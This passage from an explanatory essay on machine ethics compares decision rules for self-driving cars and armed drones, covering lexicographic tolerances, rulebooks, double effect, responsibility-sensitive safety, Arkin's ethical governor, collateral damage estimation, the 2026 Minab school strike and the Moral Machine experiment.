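Tolerances can also make preferences run in a circle. Economists call a strict order with a fixed tolerance a lexicographic semiorder, a model that Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, trace to the psychologist Amos Tversky. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the car has these options:

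| Option | Harm outside the car | Harm to the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| R | 0.18 | 0.10 |

P and Q tie on outside harm, and Q wins because it is safer for the passenger. R beats Q in the same way. But P and R differ by 0.08 on outside harm, so P beats R. Every option loses to another, and a program that compares them in pairs may choose whichever it checks last.

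One remedy is to measure the tolerance from the best available option. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this "slack" and gives the example of accepting a trip at most 20% slower than the fastest. Here P has the lowest outside harm, Q is within the tolerance and R is not, so the car chooses Q. However, the choice then depends on which other options are available. If the car gains a fourth option, with an outside harm of 0.06 and a passenger harm of 0.90, Q is no longer within the tolerance and the car chooses P. The car does not choose the fourth option, but adding it raises the passenger's expected harm from 0.20 to 0.30.

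Fixed thresholds, such as Wongpiromsarn's, avoid both problems because each option's score depends only on that option. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an early example, used them in a driving program and treated all scores better than the threshold as equally good. The 2024 study found that learning methods of this type perform very poorly in most cases, because the value they are meant to learn depends on the past as well as the present situation. This fault is in the training method, so it doesn't count against thresholds in a planner that calculates its risks directly.

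### How errors change the choice

The methods need different information, so different mistakes change their choices in the emergency:

| Method | What the software must estimate | An error that changes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gravest principle first | Which principles each option risks breaking | It fails to see the van, and picks B |
| Rulebook, at-fault harm first | Fault, and the harm to each person | It counts the car as at fault for hitting the pedestrian, and picks B |
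| Rulebook, harm outside the car first | Harm to each person outside the car | It puts the chance of hitting the van above 0.67, and picks A |
| Smallest total | Harm to everyone | It puts the chance of hitting the van above 0.25, and picks A |
| Maximin | Harm to each person | It puts the expected harm to someone on the pavement above 0.10, and picks B |

Raising one probability from 0.20 to just over 0.25 changes which option has the smallest total. This makes the method look the most fragile, but when two totals are close, the wrong choice is only slightly worse by the method's own measure. If every total is wrong by at most e, the chosen option can be at most 2e worse than the best one.

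Strict priority has no such limit, so an error of 0.001 at the top level can reverse the order of two options that differ greatly lower down, as in the pair of trajectories that scored 100 and 2. Small numerical errors don't change a yes-or-no label unless one moves an option across the line between "risks people" and "does not", and then the whole ranking can change. A wide tolerance protects against noise at the top level, but it also hides real differences of the same size.

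Frequent replanning makes near ties more dangerous. A car that recalculates ten times a second might start to brake, then swerve, then brake again as its estimate of the van's position changes, and do neither properly. Designers can reduce this risk by making the car keep its current plan unless another is better by a clear margin.

### Checking and explaining the choice

Rankings built from yes-or-no rules are the easiest to check. Three such rules produce eight possible ranks, and the six in Veer's road tests produce 64, few enough for a regulator to read in full. Halder and colleagues use 12 rules, two with two levels each and ten with 32 levels each, which makes 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion, combinations. A regulator couldn't read them all, and would have to check the order of the rules and the boundaries between levels, and test the results on examples.

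A weighted sum has few settings to inspect, because each pair of weights sets how much of one harm equals a given amount of another. Engineers also need to check the units. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that their top tier mixes a collision measure in square metres with a road-edge measure in metres, so the balance between the two is partly accidental. Their planner also applies a single penalty to the worst breach in each tier, so an engineer has to look at the separate record of each rule to find out which one the car relaxed.

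A strict order gives the shortest explanation, because only the highest rule on which the options differ matters. The explanation for braking would be that swerving would have put people at risk through the car's own fault. The pedestrian's lawyer would have to dispute the order of the rules or the finding of fault. Defending B by the smallest total requires estimates of two probabilities and three severities, and the van driver's lawyer could challenge any of them.

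The rules may be harder to understand than their order. Veer's and Halder's planners both express the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, such as stopping at a sign for at least a second. Halder and colleagues note that user studies have cast doubt on whether people can interpret such specifications, but add that in practice experts write them or software derives them from data.

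They also propose that a remote operator or an automated checker approve any manoeuvre that deliberately breaks a rule. Without approval, the car would fall back on a manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. In the emergency above, no option is sure to avoid a collision and a remote operator could not answer in time, so a human could approve only the ranking itself, before the trip.

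## Causing, intending and being at fault

Apart from the rulebook that puts at-fault harm first, the methods in that emergency compare only outcomes: who might get hurt, how badly and with what probability. Many people think other facts may matter too, such as whether the car causes a harm or only fails to prevent it, whether its plan depends on the harm, and who created the danger. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard argues that these distinctions matter morally, but that designers must apply them carefully because self-driving cars are so unlike human agents.

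### The case for each distinction

In Philippa Foot's 1967 paper, the driver of a runaway tram may steer towards one person instead of five, but a surgeon may not kill one person for organs that would save five. Both choices trade one life for five, so ranking the choices by deaths would not distinguish them. Foot explains the difference by arguing that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. The driver will kill someone either way, whereas the surgeon can let five patients die without killing anyone.

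The distinction can also settle a case where the outcomes are equally bad. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard describes a trolley that is taking a patient to hospital. An innocent person is on the track, and the patient will die if the trolley stops. One person dies either way, but Woollard thinks the trolley must stop, because driving on would kill the person on the track. Woollard says the same of a driverless car on a narrow road.

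The case for considering intention is that people should not be used as tools for protecting others. Suppose a car's brakes fail on a hill. It can slow down by scraping along an occupied van, or it can steer for an escape lane and risk clipping the van on the way. The van driver might suffer the same injury either way, but scraping works only if the van is there, whereas the car could reach the escape lane more easily without it.

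The case for considering fault is that if someone has to bear a danger, the person who created it has a weaker complaint than a bystander. For example, if a car avoids someone who ran into the road by swerving towards people on the pavement, those people can object.

A common objection to the distinctions based on causing and intending is that they matter little to the victim, who loses just as much if the injury is a side effect. The objection to considering fault is that the penalty can be far out of proportion to the mistake. A child who breaks a rule by chasing a ball into the road does not forfeit any protection.

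### A policy written in advance

People readily excuse a human driver's bad reflex because the driver has only a fraction of a second to react. A manufacturer has years to decide what the car will do, and programs it to stay in lane as deliberately as to swerve. The distinction between causing and allowing harm is therefore less useful for self-driving cars. A moving car that stays in lane and hits a pedestrian has caused the injury, so in most crashes every option causes harm. The distinction matters mainly when the danger comes from elsewhere, for example if a parked robotaxi could roll forward to block a runaway lorry.

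A manufacturer that chooses in advance loses the excuse of panic, but intention and fault still matter. Choosing in advance also seems to favour counting deaths, because people in Rawls's original position would have reason to want the rule that kills the fewest. Hübner and White, in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, explain how this kind of reasoning leads to a rule that minimises harm, but they object that it leaves out rights and claims. The organ case supports their objection. The philosopher John Harris pointed out in 1975 that a lottery that killed healthy people for their organs could lower everyone's chance of dying, but hardly anyone wants such a lottery.

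### Causation in software

To use any of these distinctions, software needs a test of what causes what, and the Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent (HERA) has one. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) describes HERA as a Python library built around a model checker for causal models. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues put HERA inside an agent called Juno, which rechecks its surroundings and updates its values to suit them.

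The designer lists the possible actions, the background facts, the consequences and the mechanisms that connect them. One event causes another if both happen, but the second would not happen if the software switched the first off. Lawyers call this a "but-for" test.

The but-for test does not separate causing from allowing, because a car's failure to brake is as much a but-for cause of a death as its steering. It also misses some causes. If two cars hit a pedestrian at once and either impact alone would have been fatal, neither impact counts as a cause under the test. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) adds that a person has to build the causal model beforehand and that the agent cannot revise it in a new environment.

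### The house that would not evacuate

HERA and Juno use this test to apply the *principle of double effect*, a doctrine from Catholic theology that also influences rules on civilian harm in war. It covers actions with both good and bad consequences. As Dennis and Fisher set it out, an action is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself has a utility of at least zero.
2. Every intended consequence has a utility of at least zero.
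3. At least one intended consequence has a utility above zero.
4. No negative consequence is a means to a positive one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

The formula printed for condition 2 is stricter than its wording and requires a utility above zero.

Dennis and Fisher's team applied these conditions to a smart home. In their simplified version, there is a fire, it is dark, and the house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. People can see only if the lights are on, can leave only if they can see, and are safe only if they leave. Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of +10.

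Doing both scores 10 − 1 = 9, so choosing the highest total would mean evacuating the house. But nobody would get out without the lights, so the lights are a but-for cause of people's safety. This makes them a negative consequence that serves as a means to a positive one. Condition 4 forbids this, so the house did not evacuate.

Dennis and Fisher blame only condition 4, but the printed example also fails conditions 2 and 3. The intended consequence of turning on the lights is that the lights are on, which has negative utility, so condition 2 fails. The intended consequence of the evacuation is that people leave, which has no listed utility. No intended consequence therefore has positive utility, so condition 3 fails. The full program may have avoided these two failures.

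Condition 5 forbids the other three options because none of their totals is above zero. Doing nothing and attempting an evacuation in the dark each score 0, and turning on the lights alone scores −1. Double effect is a filter, so it can reject every option, as a list of prohibitions can. The same would happen in the emergency with the pedestrian and the van if the software recorded only harms, because every total would be negative.

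The team could not agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then have a utility of zero, and the electricity use would have a utility of −1 but would not be a means to anything. The designer would also have to list safety as an intended consequence. Juno can do this automatically, because it treats a consequence as a goal of an action if the action causes it and the designer has listed it as a goal of the system. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues added this feature because users found it hard to specify the goals of each action.

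This repair is too permissive because it works for almost any harm. In the brake-failure case, a designer could give "contact with the van" a utility of zero and list the driver's injury as a separate result. The injury would then no longer count as a means to stopping, so condition 4 would allow the car to use the van as a brake. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. It might be better to apply condition 4 only to harm to people, since few would regard a unit of electricity as an evil.

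HERA's version of Kant's rule against using people merely as means deals with the van differently. A person counts as a means if the goal depends on a consequence that affects them, for better or worse. They count as an end if one of the action's goals benefits them. The rule permits an action only if everyone who is a means is also an end. HERA forbids scraping along the van because stopping depends on the scrape, which affects the van's driver, and stopping does not benefit that driver. It allows steering for the escape lane because that plan does not need the van. The result still depends on the designer recording that contact with the van affects its driver.

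### Ranking collisions by fault

Censi and colleagues used nuTonomy's research car to test a rulebook with separate rules for at-fault and other collisions. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards the car at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could slow by at most 3.5 metres per second each second. It needed about 12.9 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a collision.

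The team scored each collision by the car's expected speed at impact. When avoiding at-fault collisions had the same priority as avoiding other collisions, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When avoiding at-fault collisions had higher priority, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

By these figures, the car would still be doing about 4.1 metres per second when it hit the vehicle in its own lane. If swerving gave it one more metre, it would hit the other vehicle at about 3.4 metres per second, with a third less energy. The fault-based ranking still favours the harder impact, because the car would be to blame for the softer one.

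### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Censi and colleagues write that their example "fully captures" the idea behind *responsibility-sensitive safety*, or RSS. That overstates the similarity, because RSS mainly sets out how a car must behave before a crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. They start from the fact that no car can rule out every accident. A car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbours steer into it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, and base its behaviour on five rules:

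1. Keep far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Prevent any accident that you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

The last rule distinguishes causing harm from allowing it. The car has a duty to prevent accidents, but only by means that don't cause new ones.

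RSS turns the rules into distances. For a car following another, the minimum safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the front car brakes at up to B while the rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time and then brakes at b or harder.

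Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the gap would be 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because extreme caution would stop traffic from flowing.

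When the gaps ahead and to the side are both too small, the situation is dangerous and each car must make a "proper response". A car that is too close behind another must brake at a rate of at least b once its response time has passed. If the cars collide, a car that did not respond properly is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all cars respond properly, they will not collide with each other.

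Other researchers have checked parts of the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that the model prevents collisions along the direction of travel, and turns it into code with the same guarantee. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) proves that a car following the policy is never responsible for an accident. It also finds that when delays are included, two cars can identify different moments as the start of the danger.

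Who is responsible also depends on the parameters. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared when the regulator's limit is 8, a car 40 metres behind could respond properly and still hit it. Under RSS, the front car would then be responsible for braking too hard, even if it braked for a child.

RSS does not score how badly anyone would be hurt. If another road user fails to respond properly, the car must try to evade a collision, but without breaching its duties to everyone else. In the emergency with the van, a swerve that put the van in danger would breach those duties, so the car would have to stay in its lane and brake. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS in deontic terms, as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively.

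Fault can also depend on whether better driving would have prevented the crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test that replays a simulated crash. The other vehicle repeats its movements exactly, while the tested car follows its original path under a standard braking policy. If the vehicles no longer collide, the tested car could have prevented the crash. The test can miss preventable crashes because it doesn't check whether the car could have avoided them by steering or by braking differently.

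### Testing plans instead of outcomes

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, base part of the decision on *action plans* rather than outcome scores. An action plan specifies what an agent will do when certain reasons apply. For a self-driving vehicle, the agent is the designer of its software, which suits a policy written in advance.

A plan has to pass three tests. The agent must be able to believe that the plan would still work if everyone adopted it. An ambulance's plan to use its siren on every trip would fail this test, because drivers would ignore sirens if all ambulances did so. The plan must also do at least as much good as any other ethical plan available. Finally, it must respect autonomy, meaning it must not conflict with other people's ethical plans unless they have given informed consent.

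Let the agent's plan be "if C₁, do A₁" and someone else's be "if C₂, do A₂". The two are consistent if

◇P(A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬□P(C₁ ∧ C₂).

P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that", and □ means "rationality requires the agent to believe that". In words, the agent can believe either that both actions are possible together or that the reasons for them never apply together. Suppose a woman plans to cross the road if no cars are coming, and a man pulls her back from a car she has not seen. He has not violated her autonomy, because her plan did not apply when a car was coming.

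In Kim and colleagues' driving example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind. If the first car brakes hard, the second might hit it. If it doesn't brake, it will certainly kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. Braking passes the autonomy test, because the driver can believe that the person behind might escape injury, even if that is unlikely. Not braking fails, because a serious injury would conflict with at least some of the pedestrian's plans. The car must therefore brake, and nobody has to compare the two harms.

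This gives a sensible answer, but it depends on treating certainty very differently from near-certainty. Braking would still pass if it had a 99% chance of killing five people in the car behind. In the emergency with the van, no option is certain to hurt any particular person, so all three pass the autonomy test. If they also pass the test of universal adoption, the car chooses the one that does the most good, which is to cross the line towards the van. It would do the same if it minimised total harm from the start. If every option were certain to injure someone seriously, none would pass.

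### Claims weighted by type of road user

In Ethical Valence Theory, everyone on the road has a claim on the car's behaviour. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) make each claim stronger the worse the person's injury would be. They also give each person a *valence*, a rank for how much the public wants the car to protect people of that type. Their example ranks young pedestrians highest, then old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. They suggest that the car could avoid age discrimination by ranking people only by how vulnerable their type of road user is.

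A "moral profile" then determines whether the car protects its passengers or someone else. Under *risk-averse altruism*, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts the passengers at severe risk. Under *threshold egoism*, it protects the passengers unless this puts someone of higher valence at severe risk. A risk is severe if the change in speed exceeds a limit, such as 6.9 metres per second for a pedestrian or 7.8 for a passenger in a frontal crash.

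Evans and colleagues simulated a car with three passengers that could hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall:

| Car's speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m/s (17 mph) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |

At the higher speed, every collision is severe. The altruistic car then minimises harm to its passengers instead of the pedestrian, while the egoistic car minimises harm to the pedestrian. The names therefore fit the cars' behaviour only when the risks are moderate. A small increase in speed around the limit can also make the altruistic car hit the child instead of the wall.

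Valences can also create bad incentives. Evans and colleagues cite Goodall's example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Hitting the helmeted rider causes less injury but penalises people for protecting themselves, while hitting the other amounts to punishing someone for not wearing a helmet.

### The cost of a precaution

American courts often judge carelessness by a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person may be negligent for not taking a precaution if

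B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, propose using it to judge self-driving cars. They compare the car's behaviour with that of a "reasonable" self-driving car, because human drivers see and react differently.

In their example, a ball rolls into the road and a child runs after it. The car drives on and kills the child. They calculate the formula for a quiet street, where the car was speeding, and for a busy highway, where it was not:

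| | Quiet street | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of stopping | $28,000 | $1,878,000 |
| Chance of death | 60% | 45% |
| Chance of serious injury | 25% | 15% |
| Chance of no accident | 15% | 40% |
| Expected loss | $1,162,965 | $868,190 |

A death counts as $1,869,000, a serious injury as $162,000 and no accident as $7,100. The last figure is the cost of a crash without injuries, but removing it would not change either result. On the street, the burden is lower than the expected loss, so Kraus and colleagues call the accident foreseeable and the car's behaviour unacceptable. On the highway, the burden is higher than the expected loss, so they call the accident unforeseeable and the behaviour acceptable.

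Calling a death with a 45% probability "unforeseeable" is misleading. The formula actually shows that the burden of stopping was too high, because the vehicle behind would have hit the car. The highway burden is about the cost of one death, so the calculation in effect treats a passenger's death as certain. If the burden were scaled by the probability of that death, stopping would be justified whenever the probability was below about 46%.

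The result also depends on when the calculation starts. Kraus and colleagues use the probabilities from three seconds before the street accident. Four seconds before, the car predicts no accident, so the expected loss is only $7,100. With the same burden, the child's death would count as unforeseeable.

A court could also apply the formula to a precaution that costs much less than an emergency stop. Suppose a car carrying one passenger passes a 35-metre queue outside a school at 10 mph instead of 17. Slowing down adds about three seconds to the trip, which costs roughly two cents at $20 an hour. A minor injury costs $42,600 on the U.S. Department of Transportation's scale, so slowing down is worthwhile if it prevents one such injury in about 2.4 million passes.

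## Armed drones and the weighing of civilian harm

Learned Hand's formula measures both the precaution and the loss in dollars. A commander planning a drone strike has to weigh civilian deaths against a military gain, but the laws of war give no unit for measuring either.

That comparison comes late in a fixed sequence, which the ICRC, the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, sets out in its casebook. The weapon and tactics must be lawful. The target must be a combatant, a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting, or a military objective. *Proportionality* matters only after that. It requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. An ICRC report on an expert meeting adds that such harm can be lawful only if the attacker also took all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise it.

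The ban on civilian targets therefore has strict priority. If a building is a working school with no military use, no advantage can justify aiming at it. For a lawful target, the commander must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Suppose a drone can destroy an ammunition lorry by day, with six expected civilian deaths, or by night, with one. If the military advantage is the same, the duty to take precautions requires the night attack. The commander must still judge whether one expected death is excessive in relation to that advantage.

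An armed drone can usually hold fire, whereas a car in an emergency has no comparable option. A list of prohibitions can therefore rule out every attack and still leave the drone a permitted option. Holding fire can also lead to harm, for instance if soldiers are waiting for air support, but their rescue legally counts as part of the attack's military advantage.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software around this sequence with funding from the US Army. His "ethical governor", which he described with two colleagues in 2009, sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapons. It works as follows:

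1. It turns sensor and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It blocks the attack if the target's identity is too uncertain or if any prohibition applies.
3. It checks that at least one of the mission's rules of engagement requires an attack.
4. It takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target and looks for the release point that breaks no prohibition and causes the least damage.
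5. It compares that damage with a limit based on the target's importance. If the damage is too high, or no release point is lawful, it tries the next most effective weapon. If none will do, it holds fire.

A table sets the limits on collateral damage according to the target's importance. A target of importance 1 justifies no collateral damage, 2 justifies low damage, 3 and 4 medium, and 5 high. Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical.

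The governor ran on a simulated drone programmed to attack every enemy it identified. In one test, enemy soldiers had gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack despite this risk because the target had an importance of 2.

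The team's invented weapon data show how much the order of the search matters:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying a small convoy | Radius of danger to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet |

The governor stops at the first acceptable weapon, so once it has found a place to drop the bomb, it never evaluates the drone's four missiles. If each missile has an independent 20% chance of destroying the convoy, firing all four would destroy it with a probability of 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and endanger civilians over a far smaller area. A commander might still prefer the bomb, but the governor selects it without comparing the two options.

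This fits poorly with *double intention*, a principle that Arkin adopts from the philosopher Michael Walzer. Double effect tolerates some unintended civilian harm. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, explains that double intention also requires attackers to try to reduce that harm, even to their own disadvantage. The governor reduces harm by moving the release point, but gives up effectiveness only when the damage exceeds the limit.

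The simulations showed that software can apply a given list of prohibitions and table of limits. They did not test whether a drone can tell a fighter from a civilian, or recognise someone who is surrendering. Arkin's team called accurate identification a major assumption. People also had to supply each target's importance, which is half of the proportionality judgement.

A person can override the system's refusal to fire. According to Communications of the ACM, the system would give its reason for refusing, require two people to authorise the weapon, and send a message to military lawyers for review. Arkin told the magazine that researchers on such projects "get little or no feedback" and that he did not know whether the Defense Department would use the design.

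In later work funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Arkin and colleagues propose grading autonomous weapons by running them through many variants of a mission, including the convoy case. Each grade has a number for legal compliance, where 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and optional letters for ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as A for double intention. Because the two are separate, a designer cannot offset an illegal use with good ethical marks. The scoring system is still under development.

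### Collateral damage estimates and casualty thresholds

Armed forces already use a procedure much like the governor's search. The American version appears in a 2009 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*. It has five levels, and planners stop at the first one that shows a low risk to civilians:

1. They confirm the target and check it against the list of protected sites.
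2. They check whether anything civilian lies within the area that the weapon could affect.
3. They look for a suitable weapon that would keep civilians outside that area.
4. They refine the attack further, for example by changing the fuse or the direction of approach.
5. If civilians are still at risk, they estimate casualties from the area affected, the number of people likely to be there at that time of day, and the protection that buildings give.

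The last level resembles the calculation for the drone over the park. It leaves out passersby, weapon malfunctions, and secondary explosions from fuel or ammunition at the target.

Commanders may then compare the estimate with a casualty threshold. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved them all. The threshold determined who made the decision, not whether a strike was legal, since 5 deaths can be excessive for a minor target and 40 may not be for a major one.

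A threshold for each strike also places no limit on the total. A thousand strikes with two expected civilian deaths each would never need Rumsfeld's approval, although together they would be expected to kill 2,000 civilians. Huemer's objection to risk thresholds applies here too.

### Whether lives and military advantage can be compared

Critics object that the last step in the legal sequence makes no sense, because deaths and military advantage have no common measure. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague admitted that the comparison is often "between unlike quantities and values". It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would give military advantage and civilian harm the same relative weight. At a 2007 course for American military lawyers, panellists' explanations of "excessive" ranged from harm that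 would "shock the conscience" to harm that was simply unreasonable.

The usual reply is that commanders weigh civilian harm against military advantage all the time. In clear cases, they do it without a common unit. Almost everyone would agree that killing 50 civilians to hit one sentry is excessive, and that a small risk to one civilian is acceptable to stop a missile aimed at a city. But these judgments give only a pre-order, a ranking that can leave some pairs of options unranked.

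The reply shows that people can make some comparisons, but a machine has to give an answer in the unclear cases too. A table like Arkin's provides those answers, and its one advantage is consistency. Suppose a commander accepts five expected deaths to destroy a tank but refuses to accept three to destroy a headquarters he considers more valuable. A fixed table would expose or prevent that inconsistency. But the tank's value depends on the battle around it. The same tank might have an importance of 5 when it is about to break through a defensive line and 2 when it is parked in a depot. Whoever assigns those numbers is still making the disputed judgement, but less of the reasoning is visible.

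### The Minab school strike

All these methods depend on correct information about the target. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported 168.

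The building had once been part of a military base. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* reports that a wall separated the building from the base by 2016, and that recent satellite images showed play areas and sports fields. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a US military inquiry had provisionally found the United States responsible. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us", according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

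Accounts of the cause differ most over the role of AI. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said it helped identify priority targets and choose weapons for them. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said that records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it, and that some staff trusted such recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site.

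Officials told The New York Times that human error probably caused the strike and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the base had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note about them, but that the note went unseen.

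These accounts are partly compatible, because an outdated record could have misled both the software and the people checking it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, since AI can also amplify existing failures. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI could speed up this kind of error. There is little evidence so far that AI has reduced civilian harm. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that it increased during early American use of AI targeting in Somalia, though the increase could have had other causes.

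The legal dispute depends on whether the school was the target. The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If the mission is right about the point of impact, proportionality is the wrong test, because the deaths were not incidental to an attack on something else. The main question would then be what the attackers did to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

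A casualty estimate could not have made up for that failure. If planners accept the label "military facility", they expect few or no civilian deaths. Even an estimate that allowed for error might not have stopped the strike. Suppose the attack would kill 150 civilians if the building was a school, and planners saw a 5% chance that it was. The expected toll would be 7.5 deaths, well below the threshold of 30 used in 2003, which it would reach only if the chance were at least 20%. Arkin's governor could fail in the same way, because it blocks an attack on a protected building only if the building is listed as protected in its data. A better safeguard would be a separate rule that forbids an attack until someone has compared the record with a recent image.

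### Who may make the judgement

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. A 2025 draft from these talks would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In November 2025, 156 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution urging the Geneva group to complete its work with a view to negotiations. Five voted against, including the United States and Russia.

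The group's mandate ran until the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Any new protocol could not take effect until six months after 20 states had accepted it, so no treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force at the end of 2026. The general laws of war still apply, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

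Supporters of a ban take those words to mean people, who can consider the circumstances of each attack and answer for the result. Opponents reply that a commander can make the judgement in advance by limiting the area, duration and types of target, much as a carmaker ranks manoeuvres before a trip. Their argument is easier to defend for a warship shooting down missiles on the open sea than for a drone over a town, where the number of civilians near a target can change within minutes.

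The 2025 draft would probably not have covered the Minab strike, because Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person made the final call. Bloomberg also reported that the software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time to review each target had become exceedingly small. A requirement for human judgement would therefore also need to specify how much time the reviewer gets and which records they must check.

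## Taking the ranking from people's judgements

Someone reviewing a drone strike may have minutes, but a car about to crash has a fraction of a second, so any human judgement has to go into its ranking beforehand. Designers usually choose the weights themselves or use official figures such as the value of a statistical life. Some researchers propose asking the public instead.

### The Moral Machine

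The largest attempt to take the ranking from people's judgements is the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session presented 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes had failed. Staying on course would kill one group of up to five characters, and swerving would kill another. The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred.

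The website varied nine factors: humans or pets, staying or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more or fewer lives, sex, age, fitness, social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The team estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The young's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than the old's, and since each choice saved one group and killed the other, this means the young were spared about three times in four. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course were weak.

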